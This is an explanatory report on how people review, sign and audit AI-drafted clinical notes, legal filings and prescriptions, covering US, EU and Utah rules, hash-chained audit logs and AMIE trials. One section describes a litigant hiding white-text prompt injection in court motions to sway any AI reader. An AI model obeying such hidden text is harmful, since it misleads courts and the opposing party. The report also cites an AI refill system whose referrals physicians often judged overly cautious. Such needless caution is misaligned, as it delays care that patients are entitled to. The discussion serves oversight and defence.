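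In California, the doctor's review also determines whether the patient learns that AI wrote the reply. Under a 2024 law, AB 3030, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must include a notice saying so and instructions for reaching a person. The clinic can leave out both if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message, in the text quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). The California Legislature (2024) explains in its digest of the bill that a physician who breaks the rule comes under the jurisdiction of a state medical board. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) listed the requirement as existing law in August.

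The exemption gives clinics a good reason to have somebody read these messages, since patients may trust a reply less if it carries an AI notice. But it doesn't require that person to open the chart. If reading the draft is enough, the faulty replies that physicians sent unedited in the simulated inbox could have gone to patients in California without an AI notice.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have kept the notice after human review and let the clinic add that a provider had reviewed the message. That version was better for patients because it would have told them both facts. A patient who knew that AI had drafted the advice might have mentioned her kidneys before taking the drug.

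### The radiologist's signature

Section 482.26 of the same hospital regulations requires radiologists to sign reports of their own interpretations. A radiologist who signs an AI-drafted report is therefore asserting that it states their own interpretation. The radiologist can check each sentence of the draft against the images, whereas a family doctor signing a scribe's note often has only memory to check it against.

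A radiologist who has the images may still not read them independently, as the mammogram experiment with false AI ratings showed. The radiologist also depends on the referral. If the referring doctor asks about a cough and leaves out the patient's weight loss, the radiologist may give too little weight to a small shadow on the lung.

A radiologist who finds an error after signing can add a correction, called an addendum. The referring doctor may already have acted on the original report, so a serious correction also warrants a phone call. Hospitals must keep the images for at least five years, which lets another radiologist reread them in a dispute.

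### What the rules mean by review

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they act within their licence, no other law forbids the use, and they review all records created with AI according to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also disclose their use of AI to patients, although the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* notes that the law doesn't specify how.

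The bill was originally clearer about the purpose of the review. As introduced in the Texas Legislature, it required practitioners to ensure that the information was accurate for that patient before entering it in the record. A summary from the House stage still described a review to ensure that the data was "accurate and properly managed". The final text mentions neither accuracy nor timing and leaves both to the board's general standards.

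The law's scope is also unclear. The duty to review applies to practitioners who use AI "for diagnostic purposes", which may not cover a scribe that only writes up the conversation. If the scribe also suggests a diagnosis, the duty probably applies to the whole note. Penalties are up to $5,000 per year for each negligent violation and up to $25,000 for each deliberate one, and a licensing agency can discipline someone who breaks the law three or more times. Doctors facing these penalties would have good reason to ask what counts as a sufficient review.

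California has since added protection for clinicians who disagree with AI. In September, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a law that lets doctors and other licensed providers use their own judgment when AI informs a patient's care. *Legislative Analysis* (Medical Board of California, 2026) describes a bill on the same subject, AB 1979, whose July version required clinics and hospitals to take "reasonable steps" to preserve that judgment. Such protection could help a nurse whose employer expects staff to follow the software, but it does little for a clinician who has no time to form an opinion. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom vetoed two other AI bills meant to protect health care workers.

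In England, much of the guidance on AI scribes concerns the organisation that chooses them. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its second version, advises on piloting products and integrating them with other systems. NHS England tells professionals to check whether their organisation has approved a scribe, and what rules apply, before using it. Patients need not give explicit consent when a clinician uses a scribe for their care, but the clinic must be open about using it, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

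Careful selection matters because regulators do little to screen scribes. Stanciuc reported in August 2026 that 27 scribes were in use and none was regulated as a medical device. An organisation that pilots a product can learn which errors the product tends to make and tell clinicians where to look, which is more useful than just telling them to be careful.

The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, takes a similar approach. In September 2025 it issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-led group that includes industry. The guidance has seven elements, including governance, data security, quality monitoring and voluntary reporting, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*. The Joint Commission calls the document "initial" and "high-level", and recommends continuing education for staff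 on using AI properly. Hospitals don't have to follow the guidance, according to Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. The Joint Commission has since launched a certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly, 24x7 reported, but this is also voluntary.

*New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) states that it is unclear who in the United States must set the rules, validate the models and pay when something goes wrong. Until someone settles this, a hospital can adopt all seven elements and still leave each doctor to decide what checking a note involves.

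The EU's AI Act is more specific about the reviewer. Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital would break this rule if it gave the job to a junior employee who was not allowed to reject the software's advice.

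The articles do not specify what the overseer must do with each output. A competent radiologist with full authority could approve a report without opening the images, and the hospital might still have met its duties under Article 26. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to do the job, but the Act sets no minimum.

Under the postponement, these duties start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including software that reads scans. An AI scribe that only writes up what people said may fall outside the high-risk category, so many European doctors may sign AI-drafted notes that neither article covers.

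A clinic could write its own, better definition of what a signature certifies. For a scribe's note, it could require the signer to compare every drug, dose and change in treatment with the chart or the recording, and to check that the rest makes sense. This would still miss some omissions, but a doctor would know what the signature meant, and a colleague could later test whether what it certified was true.

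### Approving a consultation that an AI conducted

Scribes write up a consultation that the signer attended. Google has tested a system in which AI conducts the consultation and a physician can approve it later, from a different place. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calls the system guardrailed AMIE, after Google's medical chatbot AMIE.

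The chatbot interviews the patient by text but may not give a diagnosis or advice about that patient's treatment. A second AI program checks each reply and rewrites any that contain such advice. After the interview, the system drafts a SOAP note and a message to the patient with the likely diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript and can edit them. The physician then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation, and remains responsible for the decision.

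Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with the AI, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three were barred from giving individual advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had conducted the interview, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

The AI kept to the ban in 90% of interviews, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 91.7%, and the physicians in 71.7%. The AI also asked about more of the warning signs in each scenario. After review, the panel rated overall quality favourably in 68.3% of the AI's cases, 43.3% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases, and 35% of the physicians' cases. Reviewing the AI's work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

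The physicians' review added less than these results suggest. The physicians accepted the AI's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Their edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 scenarios and made it worse in 13. The panel also judged that the physicians had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios.

Some of this may reflect disagreement about what a good note looks like, since the reviewers often shortened the AI's long notes and had no training in the task. They did better with invented details, which Vedadi and colleagues found they consistently corrected. That makes sense, because reviewers can check the transcript to see whether a patient mentioned a symptom, but choosing between two diagnoses takes judgment, and the AI was already good at that.

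The trial probably underestimated how well the human interviewers can perform, because they were not used to withholding advice or working by text. It used actors instead of real patients, so it could not follow anyone up to see whether the approved plans were safe. The AI model is now old, and the researchers worked for Google's parent company, which paid for the study.

Even so, the trial helps identify which parts of approval can happen later. A physician can check a note against a transcript just as well that evening as during the interview, and perhaps better without a patient waiting. In one scenario, the AI left pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and therefore treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The reviewer could find the pain in the transcript, but the transcript would not have helped if the AI had never asked where it hurt.

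A text interview also can't show that a patient looks pale or winces when she moves. The reviewing physicians wanted more flexible ways to contact patients and escalate their care. A clinic using such a system should let physicians call the patient before approving anything, and should limit how long a case can wait, because a patient whose stomach pain was mild at noon may be seriously ill by evening.

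Real patients have since used a version of AMIE, but with closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat live and could interrupt. Afterwards, the physician corrected any errors with the patient, who then saw a different clinician as planned. The supervisors never had to stop a chat, and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases.

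Even with no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%. AMIE may also have made mistakes that didn't lead to a stop, because the supervisors could correct less serious errors without ending the chat. The clinic excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. The patients' own clinicians wrote more practical and cost-effective treatment plans than AMIE did.

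One physician watched each patient's chat, and another clinician saw the patient at the appointment. No patient was treated on the basis of a plan that a physician had only approved remotely, so the study can't show that later approval would be safe or save time. In a fairer test, real patients would receive a treatment plan that a physician had approved from the transcript, a second clinician would examine them the same day, and researchers would count how often the examination changed the plan.

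## What an audit trail must record

A physician who approves an AI's consultation in the evening can check only what the system saved. The same is true of anyone who investigates an error months later, when the doctor may have forgotten the visit and the vendor may have replaced the model. *In Healthcare, an AI Mistake Can Cost a License or a Life* (Chasse, 2026) lists the questions a hospital may later have to answer: what the system did, which data it relied on, who reviewed the output, and whether they accepted, changed or rejected it. Without a record, finding the answers depends on luck, as in *Farris*, where a file name exposed the AI drafting.

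### Ten fields of a useful record

Suppose a clinic is investigating the signed note with the wrong metformin dose. Each field in its audit trail could answer a different question.

| Field | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Exact input | Did the recording or transcript that the software received include the doctor lowering the dose? |
| Model and version | Which other notes came from the same version and may contain the same error? |
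| Instructions | Did the clinic's template tell the software to carry forward the patient's current drugs? |
| Sources retrieved | Did the software take the dose from an old prescription? |
| Raw output | Was the wrong dose in the draft, or did a person add it? |
| Human edits | What did the doctor change, and was the dose part of it? |
| Reviewer's identity and role | Was the person who approved the note in the room during the visit? |
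| Time | Did the approval come before or after the latest kidney result? |
| Decision | Did the reviewer approve the draft, reject it or pass it to someone else? |
| Version released | Is the text in the chart the text that the doctor approved? |

Some of these fields could have settled recent disputes between lawyers and judges. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a lawyer named Knaak admitted using AI to draft a memorandum that cited nonexistent cases, but said he had given the program real cases from his own research. A saved copy of the input would show whether he had. In a patent case, Judge Julie Robinson had to order the lawyers to say which AI platform they had used and whether their client knew, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025). *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* quotes a ruling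 about another lawyer, who said she had relied on "established legal research platforms" but did not name one in her first response.

The record also needs to accompany the document. Ehrlich (2025) describes *Lacey*, a case in which lawyers at one firm used AI to generate an outline and sent it to co-counsel at another firm, who put its false citations into a brief. Nobody at either firm had checked them. When the special master queried two of the citations, the firm deleted those two and resubmitted the brief with the other false ones still in it. If the outline had come with a record of its history, co-counsel could have seen that the citations had not been checked.

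The system has to save the raw output when the AI produces it. A generative model can answer the same request differently each time, so running it again may not reproduce an error. The system also has to record the model's instructions, including what the doctor typed and the standing instructions that the vendor or clinic wrote for every note. A vendor that considers its instructions a trade secret could log only their version number and keep the text for an investigator.

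Rejected drafts belong in the log too. A clinic that keeps only the notes its doctors approved will underestimate how often the software makes mistakes, and may not notice when a new version makes more of them.

### JMOR Properties and the wrong draft

In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), the lawyer Barry Leff said he had checked his work and then submitted the wrong file. His petition to Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal cited a nonexistent decision of that court. On June 30 the court dismissed the petition and ordered him to explain why it should not sanction him.

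Leff replied that he normally lets AI do the research and write the first draft, then verifies every citation and revises the text. He said he had done so here and removed all the false citations, but had made his final edits in the wrong version and filed the AI's initial draft. He attached the petition he said he had meant to file.

In August the court referred him to the Florida Bar. It did not decide whether his story was true, because even if he had filed the wrong draft, he still had to verify its citations. The attached petition was also seriously flawed because it left out a line of decisions, going back to at least 1979, under which the court had no jurisdiction over such orders.

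A dated version history could have supported Leff's account by showing that the corrected petition existed before he filed the uncorrected one. Without that history, the court could not easily tell whether he had finished the corrected petition in time or had made the corrections after the order. Hopkins argues that organisations should go further and tie each approval to a specific version, so that nobody can quietly replace what the reviewer checked.

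Software can do this with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

When a lawyer approves a brief, the software stores the brief's fingerprint with the approval. When someone tries to file a brief, the software calculates that file's fingerprint and blocks the filing if the two don't match. If Leff had approved his corrected petition in such a system, the software would have blocked the AI's first draft. But it would have allowed the corrected petition, which ignored the controlling law.

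Even a harmless edit then requires a new approval. So does converting a Word document to PDF, because it changes the file, so the reviewer should approve the final PDF. Version binding also can't help when the reviewer approves the wrong text. In the London practice, the staff member saved the uncorrected summary, so its fingerprint would have matched the approval.

A digital signature can identify the person who approved the file, which a hash can't do. The signer has a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key that anyone may have. The signer's software uses the private key to sign the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the private key produced the signature and that the file has not changed since. The check doesn't prove who used the key. If a doctor leaves a computer unlocked, a colleague may be able to sign with the doctor's key.

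### How a hash chain exposes a later edit

Fingerprints of single files don't protect the log itself, because someone could change an entry and its fingerprint together. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous entry's fingerprint in each new one:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), record n)

H is the hash function, and h(n) is the fingerprint of entry n. This example replaces SHA-256 with a much weaker rule so that the arithmetic can be followed by hand. The rule multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the new record, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 100.

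Suppose the patient had been taking 850 mg of metformin and the doctor lowered the dose to 500 mg. The draft still listed 850 mg, and the doctor saved and approved the note without noticing. After the patient came to harm, someone changed the second entry to show 500 mg.

| Entry | Original log | Recalculated after the change to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI drafts a dose of 850 mg | 7 × 100 + 850 = 1,550, so 550 | 550 |
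| 2. The doctor saves version 2 with a dose of 850 mg, later changed to 500 mg | 7 × 550 + 850 = 4,700, so 700 | 7 × 550 + 500 = 4,350, so 350 |
| 3. The doctor approves version 2 | 7 × 700 + 2 = 4,902, so 902 | 7 × 350 + 2 = 2,452, so 452 |

An inspector who recalculates the chain gets 350 for the second entry, but the log still contains 700. If the culprit has also replaced 700 with 350, the mismatch appears at the third entry instead, where the inspector gets 452 and the log contains 902.

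An administrator who controls the whole log can replace 902 as well. The altered chain is then consistent throughout, so an inspector who has only the log will find nothing wrong. SHA-256 doesn't prevent this, since a computer can recalculate thousands of entries in a moment.

The remedy is to give the latest fingerprint to someone the log's keeper doesn't control, such as an insurer or a timestamping service. If the clinic sent 902 to its insurer on the evening of the visit, anyone who compared that number with the rebuilt chain's 452 would see that the log had changed. The insurer can't learn anything useful about the patient from a SHA-256 fingerprint of a whole chain. The outside copy also makes it possible to detect that the most recent entries have been deleted. The chain alone isn't enough for this, because the remaining entries still match one another. If the clinic sends one fingerprint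 a day, the keeper has up to a day to rewrite new entries undetected.

Requiring doctors to sign their own entries adds protection, because someone who rebuilds the chain must also forge their signatures. Signing adds little if the clinic's administrator holds all the doctors' private keys. Neither the chain nor the signatures can correct an entry that was false when it was made, so if a nurse approves a note from a doctor's account, the record will still name the doctor as the approver.

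### Elliott and the text that people couldn't see

A fingerprint can show that a person and an AI system received the same file, but they may still have read different text in it. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against New York Bariatric Group, filed motions containing white text in a three-point font. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the text instructed any AI model reading a motion to make its output agree with Elliott.

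This technique, called prompt injection, involves hiding instructions in material that an AI system processes. Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader noticed the unusual white space while reading the filings on paper. Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review court records, so the instructions had no effect. Elliott described the hidden text as an "audit" of the court's systems. After a warning, he hid more text, including jokes and a link to a cartoon.

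In August 2026 Spader let the lawsuit continue but barred Elliott from filing electronically. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that Spader compared the hidden text to a private communication with the judge, which the opponent can't see or answer. He also wrote that lawyers and self-represented parties must know and review what they put into AI systems and what comes out.

404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT, which ruled against Elliott. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. It did not mention the text until they asked, though this was only one test of one product.

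The "exact input" in an audit trail must therefore include the text that the software extracted, as well as the original file. Hidden words would not show in an image of the page, and the file's fingerprint would still match. Alston & Bird recommends pasting a PDF's text into a plain text editor, which makes hidden words visible. A hospital that receives hundreds of letters a day could use software to compare the extracted text with the visible text, and send any letter with a large difference to a person before the AI summarises it.

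Paper isn't a complete solution. As Elliott pointed out to 404 Media, someone could print very faint text on a page that the court later scans.

### What European law requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act does not specify which data to record.

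Article 12 of the EU AI Act gives a detailed list only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Software that reads medical scans falls only under the general logging duty, so its log could meet Article 12 without the name of the radiologist who approved the report.

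A hospital should record the reviewer's name anyway, because it must assign oversight to competent people and may have to prove that it did. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisation chart is not enough. It recommends evidence of who the reviewer was, what authority they had, when they should intervene, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

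Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out how long providers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control. The period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same period for organisations that use the systems. Patients often discover an error later than that and have years to sue, so six months is too short for most clinical uses. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a diagnostic system's purpose requires a much longer period.

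The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed these duties to 2027 and 2028, attributes the heavier-than-expected compliance burden partly to delays in preparing technical standards. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the fixed dates replaced a proposal to make the start date depend on whether supporting measures were ready.

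Most medical AI will eventually have to comply. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that medical devices stay in the high-risk category, except for a narrow group that manufacturers may certify themselves. Law firms have less to do because draft Commission guidelines, summarised by Cuatrecasas, exclude lawyers' tools from the high-risk category for the administration of justice, on the grounds that lawyers do not act on behalf of a court.

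The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classes court software that drafts the reasoning of a judgment as high-risk, but not software that only transcribes hearings. The Commission accepts that errors in a transcript could affect fundamental rights, but bases the classification on whether the software is intended to help a judge research or interpret the facts and the law. That may be the right reading of the Act, but it means the logging rules don't cover some software that can make consequential errors.

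### American rules and a format for health records

The closest American match to the ten fields is 21 CFR Part 11, the FDA's 1997 rules on electronic records and signatures. They apply to records that the FDA requires, such as those from drug factories and clinical trials, so they don't cover most patients' charts.

Section 11.10 requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the date and time of each entry that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change may not obscure the earlier information, and the trail must last at least as long as the record. Under section 11.50, a signed record must display the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. Section 11.70 requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can move it to another document by ordinary means.

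Stating the meaning of a signature would be useful in every clinic. A nurse who marks a note "reviewed for spelling" has taken on less responsibility than a doctor who marks it "approved for treatment". But Part 11 does not require the record of a signature to show which sources the signer opened. It also lets someone who signs several records in one session enter both an ID and a password for the first and only one of the two for the rest. This saves time but makes it easier to approve a batch without reading it. FDA said in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing some Part 11 requirements, including the one for audit trails.

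The security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to have mechanisms that "record and examine" activity in systems containing electronic health information (45 CFR 164.312(b)) and to review those records regularly. The rule doesn't specify which fields a log must include. Because it is mainly about security, a log showing which employees opened a patient's chart could satisfy it without containing the AI's draft or the doctor's edits.

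The standards organisation HL7 publishes FHIR, a widely used format for exchanging health data that can hold much of this information. A FHIR record called Provenance can point to one version of a note and show when someone created or changed it, who took part, and which earlier documents they used. It can list the software and the doctor as separate participants and include a digital signature. Another record, AuditEvent, covers actions such as opening or exporting a chart. HL7 has also been developing a guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, which covers how to label data that AI produced or influenced.

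These labels would let a second hospital see that AI had drafted a medication list and which doctor had approved it. But a clinic could still leave the fields blank, and the information may be lost when a doctor copies a paragraph from one note into another. A hospital should therefore check that the labels remain when staff reuse notes in their usual ways.

### A proposal with working code

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record that covers an AI system from the choice of a model and its training data to its use and repair. In one scenario, a health system adopts NoteAssist, a program that drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans. Months later, its safety office notices delays in following up abnormal results. Investigators then need to know which version was running, how its templates had changed, how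 often clinicians accepted drafts with few edits, and who had approved expanding the pilot. In practice, this information is often spread across vendor documents, configuration files and emails.

One design captures events automatically and prompts people to record decisions. It stores both in one tamper-evident sequence, which auditors can search and verify. A vendor that won't share its raw logs with a hospital could publish a signed reference and a few facts, such as the model version and a file's hash.

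The researchers built part of the design as an open-source Python library. One component records the settings and test results when a developer trains a model. Another records hashes of each request and response when people use the model, along with the response time and an optional short preview. A command-line tool lets managers enter an approval, a waiver of a normal control, or a formal statement about matters such as licensing, with the responsible person's name and reasons. The library chains these events with SHA-256, and a checking program reports the first entry that doesn't match.

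Putting approvals and technical changes in the same sequence is the best part of the proposal. An investigator could see that a hospital changed NoteAssist's template on Monday and that nobody approved it until Friday. But the approvals cover models, data and deployments, so a hospital would still have to add each doctor's decision about each note. It would also have to store the text of each request and response elsewhere, because the text can't be recreated from the hashes.

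The library keeps its chain in an ordinary file, so someone who controls that file could rebuild the chain. Ojewale and colleagues suggest anchoring such files to an outside timestamping service. Their example shows that the software can run with few changes to existing programs, but not that it helps anyone investigate a real injury. They leave it to future studies to examine how auditors use such records and whether keeping them changes people's behaviour.

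### A click is weak evidence of review

An approval entry shows that someone using the doctor's account clicked a button. Reading times can reveal approvals that were too fast for a real review, and a log of opened files can show that the doctor never opened the kidney result. Neither record can show that a doctor who opened the result understood it.

A clinic or law firm can get better evidence of review by asking the reviewer for something the draft doesn't contain. A doctor could enter a dose before seeing the draft, which also guards against anchoring. A law firm's reviewer could record the page on which each cited case states its holding. People can fill in these fields carelessly too, but a wrong answer is easier to detect than an unread note.

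An audit trail also records the order of events but not their causes. If missed follow-ups rise a week after a software update, the cause may be the update or a shortage of nurses. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that finding the cause still takes interviews and judgment.

### Privacy and retention

Storing the text is cheap. A 15-minute consultation produces about 2,250 words, and even with the draft, edits and retrieved sources, the record may be smaller than one photograph. A compressed recording takes up perhaps 4 megabytes, so 10,000 consultations need about 40 gigabytes, which fits on an inexpensive memory card. Protecting the data, searching it and paying someone to review it cost more.

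The log may also duplicate the patient's most private information and expose it to people who have no access to the chart. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping sensitive content to a minimum and recording who looks at the log. Instead of the text itself, a clinic can store a pointer to the chart and a hash, which is a digital fingerprint of the text. But a plain hash does not hide a short, predictable fact such as a birth date, because a computer can hash all of the about 36,500 dates in a century in less than a second and see which one matches. Combining the date with a long random number before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

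Keeping the text outside the chain also lets the clinic delete it without breaking the chain. The clinic can still use the fingerprint to confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but not to recover the text. A clinic that deletes its recordings after a week therefore can't use their fingerprints to find out what the doctor said. It could keep recordings longer for visits that involved a high-risk drug or led to a complaint.

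### Privilege and disclosure in lawsuits

Saved prompts are a particular concern for lawyers because they may contain a client's secrets, which attorney-client privilege often protects, or a lawyer's plans for a case, which American courts usually protect as work product. American courts have disagreed about whether these protections cover conversations with chatbots. Particle's *US Lawyers Warn AI Chats Are Discoverable After New York Ruling* reports that in February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ordered a defendant, Bradley Heppner, to hand over 31 documents he had generated with Claude. Rakoff reasoned that a chatbot can't have an attorney-client relationship with its user, and that users shouldn't expect privacy under Claude's terms. A magistrate judge in Michigan took a more protective view of a self-represented litigant's ChatGPT conversations.

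In June, The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reported that Justice Rhonda Fischer, a New York state judge, had blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research and litigation work product. These rulings don't settle whether a law firm's own logs would be protected. The firm has a stronger claim when its lawyers write the prompts for a case, especially if its contract with the vendor guarantees confidentiality.

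Even if a lawyer's prompts are protected, the fact that the lawyer used AI and how the lawyer checked the result may not be. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) quotes Judge Nina Wang, who rejected a claim that her standing order on AI encroached on work product. The Sixth Circuit also rejected the privilege claim in *Whiting*. A law firm should therefore keep its verification records separate from the prompts, so it can show a judge who opened each cited case, and when, without revealing its strategy.

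Logs that could clear a doctor could also support a patient's lawsuit, so some organisations may prefer to keep fewer of them. Once an organisation expects a lawsuit, however, it must keep the relevant records and suspend any routine deletion of them. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, courts can act when a party loses electronic evidence it should have preserved, but they can impose the harshest measures only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of that evidence.

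Hashes can make logs easier to use in court. Under Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify that a copy matches the original data, typically by comparing their hashes, and usually does not have to testify about it at trial. The other side can still argue that the original entry was false.

### Watching the reviewers

An audit trail detailed enough to show whether doctors check their notes can also be used to rank the doctors by speed. Managers might discipline the slowest, who may be the ones opening the recordings to check their notes. Doctors who expect punishment for unedited drafts can change a few harmless words, and doctors who expect punishment for fast approvals can leave a note open without reading it. The data would then become less useful for finding unsafe work.

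Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. It does not limit how managers may use logs of a reviewer's clicks, although privacy and employment laws may. Ojewale and colleagues warn that the existence of logs should not legitimise worker surveillance.

A hospital could agree with its staff that it will use review times and edits to set workloads and improve the software, and that it will examine an individual's log only after a complaint, an injury or a clear sign that the person approved outputs without reviewing them. The log should also record every manager who opens it, so that staff can check whether the hospital is keeping to the agreement.

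## Moving from checking everything to checking a sample

A clinic or law firm that logs what its reviewers approve, change and reject can use those records to decide whether every output still needs a reviewer. If reviewers rarely find anything wrong, the organisation may release the software's outputs without prior review and check only a sample afterwards, in effect reclassifying the task from agent-assisted to agent-safe. Utah is trying this with prescriptions in stages, so that each stage provides evidence for the next.

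### The Utah prescription pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules to let a company test an AI product. In October 2026, Nolla Health's software began prescribing acne treatments to adults without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the software uses facial images and structured clinical data and can choose only from preapproved treatments. It doesn't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne, so most wrong choices should be easy to reverse.

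An older pilot covers renewals of existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic to renew 192 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software looks for a newer prescription in a national network and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. It then renews the prescription or passes the request to a physician. It may not handle controlled substances or change a treatment.

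| Stage | Nolla Health: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything before release | A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients | A physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients |
| Check everything after release | A physician reviews prescriptions daily, up to the 500th patient | Physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients |
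| Check a sample after release | A physician reviews a sample every week | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals every month |

In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription, but in the second, the patient may already be taking the drug by the time the physician sees the prescription. Drug Topics (2026) quotes an expert who says that a Doctronic physician will still be listed as the prescriber in the later stages, although the AI will make the decision. The agreement allows for this by protecting providers from discipline merely for being the named prescriber. That physician is not a named verifier, because he or she has not approved the renewal. Doctronic must tell pharmacists that AI generated the renewal, which makes the name less misleading.

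In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). It added that Doctronic had to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the second stage, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. The agreement lists measures for each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but gives no pass marks.

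Utah can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

A draft state law would limit how far other companies could follow. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that neither checking a sample nor checking an output after it reaches the patient would count as "meaningful review". Software that prescribes without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. The distinction is sensible because a later check may help the next patient but cannot prevent the error it finds.

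### The first five months of renewals

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, so a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

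The 97% figure is too high because the second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned. A second opinion could therefore turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If the second physician had also reviewed the renewals the first had accepted, they would probably have questioned some.

The physicians were also judging information that the AI had gathered. If a patient's doctor told her to take less metformin but didn't change the prescription, her bottle and the prescription network would still show the old dose, and the AI and the physician might both approve it.

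The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. According to TechTarget, the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the tuned system would approve requests the old one had refused, and the earlier agreement rate doesn't measure how well it would handle those requests.

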